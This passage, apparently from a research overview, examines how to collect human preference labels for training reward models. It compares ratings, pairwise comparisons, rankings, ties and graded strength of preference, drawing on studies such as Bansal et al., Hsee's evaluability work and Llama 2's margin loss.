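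Much of the advantage may also come from length. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the document meant to be better was also longer. To test this, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones, and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. The lawyers chose the excellent document in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% originally.

The researchers separate the effect of length, L, from everything else that made the documents better or worse, Q:

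- before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length is associated with about 66% of the original advantage over chance. If the documents had been equally long, lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. This is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different pairs, and length may have raised the rubric figure too.

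The calculation assumes that making a document longer changes nothing else about it. Extra length can contain useful analysis, so the 13.3 points aren't all bias. The share of the advantage left after removing the effect of length is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

The lawyers compared documents so quickly that they could plausibly have relied on length. The reported differences in length imply that the three documents in a typical task had about 4,500 words in total. The lawyers made three comparisons in less than six minutes, so they would have had to read at around three times an ordinary pace to finish every document even once. They probably skimmed, which saved time but also made it easier to favour the longer document. In a chat project that measured only time and agreement, the same behaviour could look like efficiency.

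### Captions, paintings and summaries

Three other experiments tested comparisons against simpler scales. The smallest, reported in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had eight people judge how well captions described images. They rated ten captions from 1 to 5, then made ten comparisons between captions of different images and ten between captions of the same image.

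A rating took 10.16 seconds on average, and the two kinds of comparison took 9.45 and 9.52. The researchers describe this as faster labelling but concede that the difference isn't significant. Comparing captions of different images was faster than rating for only five of the eight people, and comparing captions of the same image was faster for only four.

People agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated each one separately. After the researchers converted the separate ratings into comparisons, two participants agreed on 85% of pairs on average. When participants compared captions directly, they agreed on 95% of pairs for captions of different images and 90% for captions of the same image. But the pairs weren't equally difficult. In the dataset's existing ratings, captions of different images were 2.57 points apart on average, captions of the same image 1.16 points, and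 the ten separately rated captions about 1.39 points.

The fairest comparison is between the 85% and the 90%, because those pairs were similarly far apart. The 95% mostly reflects that people agree most on obvious differences. The conversion also left out pairs that a participant had rated equally, which probably removed some of the hardest ones and raised the ratings' agreement. Comparing does seem to have improved agreement, but a difference of five percentage points is weak evidence with only eight people and ten pairs.

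Minni and colleagues suggest that comparing saves more time on harder tasks. They cite an art study by some of the same researchers in which ratings took 27 seconds and comparisons took 10. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another art study, suggests the opposite. In it, 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists and 50 paintings in each of three categories. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

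Experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about 7. Comparing a pair took roughly 40 seconds on average, and rating a painting took roughly half a minute. Most of the extra time came from the number of pairs, which was 612 in each category out of a possible 1,225.

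Those repeated judgements may also explain much of the higher agreement. Each painting appeared in an average of 24.5 pairs, so its place in an expert's ranking came from many comparisons, while its rating came from one judgement. Differences in how strict the experts were can't explain the gap, because W depends only on the order in which each expert ranked the same 50 paintings. Familiarity with the paintings could also have raised agreement, since the experts always rated all of them before comparing them.

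For a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into wins, ties and losses on the same 612 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373 for the actual comparisons and 0.309 for the converted ratings. Some of this gap comes from using a coarse 5-point scale. If one expert rates two paintings 4 and 3 and another rates both 4, the converted labels disagree, even though both experts may prefer the first painting.

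A project with a limited budget might do better to collect ratings from several experts than comparisons from one. The order from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the order from all five experts' comparisons, while the order from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the order from all five experts' ratings. The one expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons, and the three experts needed less than an hour and a half between them for the ratings. The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does, but they offer little reason to pay five times as much for one expert's comparisons.

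The study could also have used fewer comparisons. When the researchers tested smaller sets of pairs, using an AI model's judgements in place of the experts', the ranking had almost stopped changing well before 612 pairs. The researchers also combined the two formats. They took the order of the paintings from the comparisons and used ratings on which the experts agreed closely to place that order on a scale from 1 to 5. A project could do the same by comparing most responses and rating only a few.

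The better format can also depend on which quality people are judging. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had people judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four by different AI systems and one reference summary. Some people rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and others ranked each article's five summaries from best to worst without ties. Three people judged each summary in each format. The table shows agreement on individual labels (Krippendorff's alpha) and the correlation between the systems' average scores in two separate halves of the data.

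| Quality judged | Alpha, rating | Alpha, ranking | Half-to-half correlation, rating | Half-to-half correlation, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ranking gave more consistent labels for coherence, on which the summaries differed noticeably. It also removed the effect of some labellers being stricter than others, which lowers alpha for ratings even when people agree on the order. For repetition, most ratings were 7, which meant no repetition. People who ranked still had to put equally good summaries in some order, and they told the researchers this was difficult. Steen and Markert think these arbitrary orders lowered agreement.

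The same thing could happen with chat responses. Two correct answers to a simple factual question may be equally good, in which case a forced choice would record an arbitrary preference, while ratings would show that both are fine. On a harder request, where the responses differ in organisation or judgement, comparing them might be more consistent than rating them.

Accounting for time changes the result slightly. For coherence, ranking also ordered the systems more accurately per minute of work. For repetition, ranking was less efficient at first but caught up as people did more work, because it took less time overall. The half-to-half correlations were above 0.9 in both formats, so either could be used to identify reliably which system was better on average. The format therefore matters less for evaluating finished models than for collecting a dependable label for each response.

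### When reading takes most of the time

Comparing requires a labeller to read two responses before she can give one label. Let r be the time it takes to read a response, s the time to choose a score and c the time to choose between two responses. The cost of judging one pair is

- two ratings: 2r + 2s
- one comparison: 2r + c

As the reading time r grows, a comparison saves a smaller share of the labeller's time. A 300-word response takes about 75 seconds to read. If a score and a choice each take five seconds, rating two responses takes 160 seconds and comparing them takes 155, a saving of 3%. Comparing could take longer than rating if the labeller rereads the first response. With two-second clips and the same decision times, two ratings would take 14 seconds and a comparison 9, a saving of 36%.

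When the two formats take nearly the same time, the choice depends on what each label contains. When one person judges similar responses on a 7-point scale, comparing them has to reduce the error variance by about a third to match two ratings. None of these experiments measured whether comparing long chat responses reduces it that much. Results from Shah and colleagues' tasks suggest that comparing can do so for some kinds of judgement, but their workers mostly judged short items and typed their scores.

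Asking labellers to both score two responses and choose between them after one reading would add only a few seconds. Broukhim and colleagues' participants did both in the same trial. A team that does this learns whether either response is good and which one is better, and can check how often the scores and choices disagree. But it can't treat the two labels as independent evidence, because someone who has just rated A above B will probably choose A to be consistent.

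### Ranking and best–worst scaling

Ranking several responses together takes less reading per comparison than judging them in separate pairs. A labeller who ranks five responses reads five texts and produces ten pairwise comparisons. If she judged those ten pairs separately and read both responses each time, she would read 20 texts. However, she has to remember all five responses while she ranks them, and may have to reread several if they are long.

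The ten pairs aren't independent. Once she has put A above B and B above C, A is above C, whether or not she compared them directly. An efficient method can sort five items with at most seven comparisons, so at least three of the pairs follow from the others. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but their order contains no more information than about 19 yes-or-no answers. A mistake about one response can also affect several pairs. If she overlooks a serious error in C and ranks it first, all four pairs that include C may be wrong.

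Separate comparisons can reveal such mistakes because they let labellers contradict themselves. A labeller might prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, which can't happen in a ranking. Zhao and colleagues found contradictions in 0.1% to 4.5% of their experts' sets of three paintings. Ranking would therefore have lost little of this information, although less experienced labellers might contradict themselves more often.

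A project that counts every pair as a new label will overestimate how much independent evidence it has. Steen and Markert found a similar problem when researchers ignore that one person has judged many summaries. In simulations with no real difference between systems, standard statistical tests produced false positives up to eight times as often as they should have. To avoid this, a project can use a statistical model that accounts for each labeller and prompt, or treat a labeller's whole ranking as one observation.

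Best–worst scaling requires fewer decisions than a full ranking. A labeller sees several responses and picks only the best and the worst. For K responses, these two choices give the order of 2K − 3 pairs, since the best beats all the others, the worst loses to all the others, and the pair containing both counts only once. That covers five of the six pairs when there are four responses, but only 15 of 36 when there are nine, because the seven in the middle remain unordered.

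The method is therefore most efficient with small sets, and it works best when the best and worst responses stand out clearly. Labellers also don't have to order middling responses that are almost equally good, a difficulty that partly explains why ranking was unreliable for repetition. But a labeller who sees four equally good responses still has to name a worst one, unless the project allows ties.

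## Why do scores and comparisons of the same responses disagree?

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses often disagree, even though a labeller who rates response A 4 and response B 3 should choose A when she sees the two side by side. Tied ratings and ordinary differences between labellers account for much of the disagreement, but seeing a second response also seems to change what people notice about the first.

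### Ties and reversals

For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both scores and comparisons of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. They split 26 Mechanical Turk workers into two groups. One group rated 1,000 responses one at a time, from 1 to 7. The other saw the same responses as 500 pairs and chose the better one or "equal", which the researchers asked them to use sparingly. Four workers labelled each response or pair.

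The researchers then combined the labels of three of the four workers. For comparisons, they took the majority choice. For ratings, they averaged each response's three scores and rounded the result to a whole number. They counted the response with the higher number as the winner, or called a tie if the numbers were equal. They also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, label about 42,000 pairs in both formats. It compared each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed.

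| Verdicts from the two formats | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison tied, ratings had a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Scores and comparisons therefore disagreed on about 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, which the paper's abstract rounds to 60%. Here, a tie in one format and a winner in the other counts as a full disagreement, whereas Shah and colleagues counted a tie as half an error. About three quarters of the people's disagreements were ties in one format only, and in the other quarter the two formats favoured opposite responses. For GPT-3.5, only 15% of disagreements were reversals of this kind.

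Rounding creates some of the ties, since averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6. The ratings were also bunched together, with about 80% of responses scoring above 4. Ties explain only part of the disagreement, because even when both formats produced a winner, people's ratings and comparisons favoured opposite responses 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of these reversals are simply people disagreeing with each other. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparison matched the verdict of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". The answer was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table gives

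40.6% + (27.5% + 17.5%)/2 = 63.1%

By this measure, ratings matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. The test slightly favours the ratings, because the combined judgement of three people varies less than one person's, so two groups of three using the same format would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time. Even so, ordinary disagreement between people must explain a large part of the 59%.

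Differences in labellers' strictness can add to the disagreement. In Zhao and colleagues' study of specialists in Chinese painting, one expert's ratings averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another's 3.65. The combined share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

GPT-3.5's inconsistency can't come from differences between labellers, because a single model gave all the labels. GPT-4 was somewhat more consistent, but its scores and comparisons still disagreed on 50% of a smaller set of pairs.

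Disagreement is also more common when the two responses are similar in quality. When people's ratings and comparisons favoured the same response, the two responses' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 points when they favoured different responses. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also finds that language models used as judges give contradictory judgments mostly on close pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), human labellers also often gave inconsistent preferences between complex, high-quality responses.

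The two formats can still agree well on the overall order of many items. For one set of texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores had a correlation of 0.85 with scores calculated from other people's comparisons. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders is

arccos(ρ)/π

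If the two formats produce normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.85, they order about 18% of response pairs differently. A project can therefore get nearly the same ranking from either format even though the labels for many individual pairs conflict.

### Density or accuracy?

Bansal and colleagues think people apply different standards when scoring responses than when comparing them. According to their abstract, people rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. The researchers asked workers to explain their labels for 50 pairs, again with different people in each format.

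One of their main examples shows the opposite. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling". One response asked briefly who was better at peeling oranges. The other told a story more than twice the permitted length and gave away the answer at the end. Neither contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, and one of those two called the shorter response "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated them gave the shorter response an average of 4.3 and the story 1.7, mostly because the story broke so many instructions.

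In another example, all three people who compared two descriptions of a video game series chose the more detailed one, but those who rated it marked it down, partly for copying the source text. In both examples, the denser response won the comparison but got lower ratings. Two chosen examples can't establish a general pattern, and the study's length measurements don't help, because the responses that people preferred and rejected in comparisons both averaged 49.5 words.

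The explanations better support the broader claim that people look for different things when they compare responses than when they rate them. People who compared tended to write about differences between the two responses, while those who rated tended to write about whether a response had followed the instructions.

### Seeing options together or alone

Psychologists had already found that people can prefer one option when they see two together and the other when they see each alone. They call the two situations joint and separate evaluation. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and they all named the salary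 they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the averages:

| How students saw the candidates | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 difference in the top row could be due to chance, but the change between the rows is much too large to be chance. Hsee attributes this change to some qualities being hard to judge alone. The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot. Those who saw one candidate therefore relied on the grade, while those who saw both could tell that one had far more experience.

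Hsee tested this by making a quality easier to judge. Students priced one or both of two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Those who saw only one player offered more for the one that held more discs ($256, compared with $212), while those who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion ($228, compared with $204). Other students also learned the best and worst distortion figures on the market, and they offered more for the player with less distortion whether they saw one or both. By analogy, showing labellers examples of good and bad responses before they start might bring their ratings closer to their comparisons.

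Later studies mostly support the basic effect. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled small cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled large one, but people who saw both valued the 8 ounces more. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, describe their replication of that work as mostly successful.

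The evidence is more mixed for distinction bias, the related idea that seeing options together makes people overestimate how much a difference will matter to them. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt and classes the outcome as mixed. That attempt is *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues. Their first experiment repeated the original finding that people who saw both options overestimated how much happier they would be to sell, for example, 160 books instead of 80.

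Hsee's students named a salary or a price whether they saw one option or both, so only the presence of the second option changed. Bansal and colleagues' main experiment also changed the kind of label, from a number to a choice. In a smaller test, they kept the 1–7 scale but showed workers both responses together. The resulting verdicts disagreed with those from the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, about the same as in the main experiment. This fits Hsee's explanation, but the researchers didn't report how often two sets of separate ratings would disagree with each other. If that figure were also near 58%, seeing the second response would have made no difference.

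The two responses about bread show how the effect could arise in labelling. A labeller who doesn't bake may not question response B's advice if she sees B alone. If she also sees response A, she knows the two conflict and has a reason to check. But the comparison makes B's extra detail and neat headings more obvious, and if she doesn't check, she may choose B because of them.

### Does a test favour its own format?

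These differences can also affect which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human labellers then judged these picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either comparisons or ratings.

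When people compared responses directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca response beat DaVinci-003's 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Choosing the Alpaca response with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and choosing it with the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated responses instead, the two improvements were almost equal: 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons.

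The human results support only half of the researchers' conclusion that each test format favours the model trained on the same format. Each win rate is uncertain by about four points, so the 0.7-point advantage under ratings is effectively a tie.

The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. In a test with a different type of reward model, the model trained on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the responses, and the model trained on comparisons won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared them. The pattern held when the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both reward models with the same formula, so the difference in training method wasn't the cause.

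This result is not very surprising, because GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels. A reward model that learned GPT-3.5's rating habits should pick responses that GPT-3.5 rates highly. Human labellers with stable habits could produce the same effect. A team that collects comparisons and tests only with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much its model has improved. Testing some responses in both formats would reveal the overestimate.

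### Which verdict is right?

In part of *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) could check which format gave the right verdict, because a program checked whether each response followed set formatting rules. They used 400 prompts with three rules each, such as an exact number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. The judges were all language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, so the results may not apply to people.

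When two responses both followed every rule, the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave them identical scores on a 1–7 scale in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them. Tripathi and colleagues then made some rule-breaking responses sound more confident. The larger judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially when a response broke only one or two rules, while their scores remained about as accurate.

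Tripathi and colleagues also tested ordinary chat responses that had no checkable answer. They took the response a judge had liked less and rewrote it to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when it compared the two, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. Some switches may have been reasonable, since a change in tone can improve a response. The researchers don't claim to measure accuracy in this part.

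The rule-checking test suits separate scores particularly well. A judge can count paragraphs without seeing another response, so a second response adds little except distractions. Under Hsee's hypothesis, comparison should help most with qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as whether an explanation leaves out something important. The study didn't test those qualities.

When a judge scores two responses separately, a tie can mean that they are equally good or that the judge missed the difference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), tied scores were common, and some language-model judges gave even the worse response in a pair an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

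Comparisons can exaggerate small differences between responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a language-model judge whose separate scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. The judge still picked winners when comparing responses, but for pairs with nearly equal scores, it often changed its choice when asked again. Side-by-side differences can also sway people, as they probably did the lawyers who favoured longer documents.

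Scores and comparisons are least likely to disagree when one response contains a plain error. One of Bansal and colleagues' prompts was a question about who Manchester United's leading goal scorer was. All three people who compared the responses chose the correct one, and those who scored them gave the correct one 7 and the wrong one 1.

For some prompts, there may be no right verdict. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each pair of responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. People often disagreed about which response was better, including when the two were of similar overall quality. In such cases, the winner chosen by a few labellers depends mostly on which labellers were asked.

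When a comparison contradicts the ratings, a project should trust the comparison more if labellers can name a specific error, and less if they can point only to length or style. A chat user normally sees one response, so a slight difference in tone that shows only side by side may never affect her. An error can harm her even if she doesn't notice it, as when she follows response B's advice and her bread goes stale.

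## Should labellers say how much better one response is?

Labellers should usually say how much better one response is, because this takes only a moment once they have read both. Their answers help separate clear preferences from near-guesses. The answers are less useful for judging which improvements matter most, since an obvious difference can be unimportant.

### What a plain comparison loses

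A labeller might reject one of two responses about bread because it recommends keeping bread in the refrigerator, and then choose between two nearly identical birthday poems. A plain comparison records each choice as one win. If the reward model starts with the same scores for both pairs, training widens the gap between the scores in each pair by the same amount.

If a hundred people judged each pair of responses, the votes might split 95 to 5 for one pair and 55 to 45 for another. Most projects collect only one label per pair, so they can't measure this difference directly. *ResponseRank* explains that the reward model can still learn some of it, because a neural network tends to score similar responses alike. If labellers prefer one kind of response in some pairs and the other kind in similar pairs, the model learns a small gap between their scores.

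In a graded comparison, labellers directly record how much better one response is. On a 4-point scale, the options might be "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better". A 5-point scale adds "about the same" in the middle, and a 7-point scale also adds "better" between "slightly better" and "much better" on each side.

A comparison rounds the labeller's impression of the difference between two responses, so the shares from the rounding calculation for rating scales apply here too. When the responses are equally good, a plain comparison keeps 64% of the information and a 7-point one keeps 96%. When one response is better by two standard deviations, a plain comparison keeps 13% and a 5-point one keeps 56%. The extra options therefore help most with clear wins, as long as labellers use them consistently.

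Asking labellers how much better one response is also helps comparisons compete with ratings. A plain comparison needs a one-third cut in error variance to match two 7-point ratings, but a 7-point graded comparison matches them without that cut.

### Should labellers be able to call a tie?

The main argument for forcing a choice is that hurried labellers can use ties to avoid comparing the responses carefully. The Bradley–Terry model also doesn't allow for ties, so projects often pay for them and then discard them. Forced choices can also reveal a small difference that ties would hide. If 55% of a large group choose response A, it is probably slightly better, even if most of them would have called the pair a tie.

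A labeller who sees no difference between responses has to make one up. Steen and Markert's labellers had this problem when they ranked summaries that were equally free of repetition. A reward model trained on these labels treats the guesses as real preferences.

Discarding ties loses less information than it seems to. When two responses are equally good, a tie adds nothing to the estimate of the difference between them. If labellers call a tie a quarter of the time, the remaining choices keep 77% of the information. Forced choices keep 64%, because they give the weakest impressions as much weight as the strong ones.

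However, discarding ties exaggerates small differences. Suppose 60% of labellers would choose A if they had to pick one response. With the same tie option, A would win about 63% of the choices that aren't ties. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did, brings A's share back to about 60%.

For *Llama 2*, Meta required labellers who supplied training data to choose a response, but let them mark their choice as "negligibly better/unsure". Labellers who evaluated the finished model used a 7-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The training format is a good compromise because it records which way a labeller leans and still lets developers treat the weakest preferences as ties.

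A single option for both "almost equal" and "unsure" combines two different situations. A labeller may be sure that two poems are almost equally good, or she may have no idea which of two drug doses is correct, in which case the difference could be very large. A separate "can't tell" option would let the project send pairs of the second kind to an expert.

### A slider between two robot behaviours

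A slider can record strength of preference more finely than a row of options. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tried a slider with a robot that serves drinks. Users watched two possible movements, P and Q, and set the slider between −1 (strongly prefer Q) and 1 (strongly prefer P).

The researchers assume that the user scores each movement by adding up features, such as which drink the robot brings and whether it reaches over the stove, with a weight for each. The robot has to learn the weights. Without noise, the slider position is

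position = (score of P − score of Q) / (α × largest possible difference)

with anything beyond 1 or −1 recorded as 1 or −1. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily a user moves to the ends. Suppose the largest possible difference is 10 and P scores 3.5 more than Q. A user with an α of 1 puts the slider at 0.35, and a user with an α of 0.7 puts it at 0.5. The robot estimates α along with the weights, so it can allow for users who favour the ends.

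A plain choice of P shows only that P's score is at least as high as Q's, which rules out some sets of weights. A slider position between the ends also gives the size of the difference, which rules out many more. Wilde and colleagues prove that without noise, the worst-case error after a series of slider answers is never larger than after plain choices about the same movements, as expected, since a slider position includes the choice.

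Real users are less exact, so the researchers add a normally distributed error to the position and round it to the slider's nearest step. With the coarsest step, the slider has only three positions: P, Q and equal. A choice with a tie option is therefore the coarsest kind of slider, and the best step size depends on how noisy people's answers are.

Wilde and colleagues report that the slider improved learning in simulations and two user studies. The advantage may be smaller for chat responses. Their robot had only a few weights to learn, so each answer could narrow them down a lot, while a language reward model has billions of parameters. An expert also can't list in advance a few features that sum up a long response.

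### Llama 2's four strengths

Labellers for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) chose the better response in each pair and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". On new pairs, the final helpfulness reward model matched the labeller's choice 80.7% of the time for "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better/unsure". The safety reward model's accuracy on safety pairs fell from 94.3% to 55.3% across the same four categories.

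Overall accuracy was only 63.2% for helpfulness and 64.5% for safety, because many of the pairs were close. Weak preferences also became much more common over the 14 weekly batches, as the chat model improved and labellers more often had to choose between two good responses. A scale that divides preferences evenly at the start of a project can therefore end up with most labels in its lowest category.

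Meta used the strengths by adding a margin, m, to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Meta tested two sets of values for m. In the set with larger values, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure".

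Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, and the labeller chose A. If she marked it "negligibly better", the loss is 0.31, the same as without a margin. It rises to 0.69 for "slightly better", 1.31 for "better" and 2.13 for "significantly better". With "significantly better", training pushes the scores apart more than three times as hard as it would without a margin, even though the model already ranks A above B.

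The table shows the helpfulness model's accuracy with each set of margins, in percent.

| Margins, from strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins helped most with the clearest preferences, but raised overall accuracy by only half a point. Meta held out 1,000 test pairs from each batch, so even a test on all 14 batches would leave each overall figure uncertain by about 0.8 points, though the difference between two models on the same pairs is somewhat more certain. The margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which could cause problems in reinforcement learning because it can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

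Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the margin's benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. Other developers have kept using preference strength in different ways. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues chose a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength instead of subtracting a margin. There is still no standard method, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing graded labels to plain wins and losses as the most common practice.

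### Would labellers give the same answer again?

The Llama 2 results are good evidence that labellers' ratings of preference strength are informative. The reward model without a margin agreed with 79.1% of the choices that labellers called "significantly better" but only 54.5% of those in the weakest category. It was trained on the choices alone, so the strength labels can't have created this pattern. Meta also found that labellers agreed with each other more often when the responses were more distinct. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) notes that labelling errors are more common among slight preferences.

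There is much less evidence about whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured this for chat responses, but it covered only ten people and 75 comparisons. They favoured the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better" (68.0% overall).

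Those two rates differ by 15 points, but the real gap could plausibly be anything from 37 points in the expected direction to 7 points in the other. Even that range is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent, when each person contributed seven or eight of them on average. The pairs were also unusual, because an AI model had chosen them for having substantially different responses and participants were judging answers to their own questions.

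The retest also measures only whether people favoured the same response both times, so a change from "much better" to "slightly better" still counts as consistent. It therefore suggests that people are more likely to favour the same response again when their preference is strong, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose the same strength again.

The researchers responded to the low consistency by leaving all 382 mild preferences out of their reward model's data. A rough calculation suggests what this cost. If a label has a chance e of favouring the wrong response, its information is roughly proportional to (1 − 2e)². Two such labels agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so

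(1 − 2e)² = 2 × agreement − 1

This gives 0.48 for "much better" and 0.17 for "slightly better", ignoring people who switched to a tie. Each "slightly better" choice would then be worth 36% of a "much better" one, and the 382 "slightly better" choices together would be worth about 137 "much better" ones. Leaving them out, rather than giving them less weight, would have discarded about a third of the information in the choices.

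The true rate of agreement for mild preferences could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. If it is close to 50%, the researchers lost almost nothing. Repeating a few hundred comparisons would give a much more precise estimate, and is a cheap test for any project that plans to drop or reweight mild preferences.

Labellers may also use the same words differently. Someone who calls every preferred response "much better" exaggerates the differences between responses, just as a labeller who favours the ends of a rating scale does. A project can correct for this by comparing each labeller's judgements of strength only with that labeller's other judgements.

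### Which improvement matters more?

A developer may need to know how strong labellers' preferences are even when every choice is perfectly reliable. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons that record only which response is better can't settle trade-offs between prompts. In their main example, one model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better style and spelling on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although most people would prefer the first.

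There is a proof that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons that record only which response is better. Suppose model 1 gives the correct dose of a drug but writes a clumsy poem, and model 2 writes a good poem but gets the dose wrong. Two developers both prefer the correct dose and the good poem, so their comparison labels are identical. One runs a health service and needs model 1, while the other runs a poetry site and would be happier with model 2. A training method that receives the same labels from both must return the same model to both, however many labels they collect, so one of them gets the wrong model.

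The proof is sound, but it shows only that plain comparisons sometimes fail, not how often. It also assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is wider, so the share of votes for each response could reveal the size of the gap. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the share of votes doesn't measure how much better a response is. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, although the second improvement matters far more.

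They don't think an ordinary graded scale solves the problem either, because 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5. Instead, they ask each labeller how much she would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, a method economists call willingness to pay. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison, though nobody seems to have timed them.

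Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation and train the model to minimise

(r_better − r_worse − w)²

where w is the adjusted amount. If A scores 1.0 more than B and w is 2.0, training widens the gap. If w is 0.5, training narrows it. A plain comparison in which A wins would widen the gap in both cases.

Three experiments compared this idea with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on plain comparisons. In the first, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, and also stated which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO, so plain comparisons were usually enough. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%, with some cases counting as right for both.

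This is the most direct evidence for their argument, but the same people supplied both the amounts and the overall preference. A labeller who has just assigned amounts to three improvements can easily add them up, so the test may partly measure whether her answers are consistent with each other.

The second experiment used an existing reward model instead of human labellers, both to supply the exact difference in quality for each pair and to score the results. Training on these differences produced a 50% higher average reward than DPO. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the richer labels would be worthwhile even if a project could afford only a tenth as many. But people's estimates of the difference are far noisier than the reward model's exact values, so this is better read as an upper limit on the benefit.

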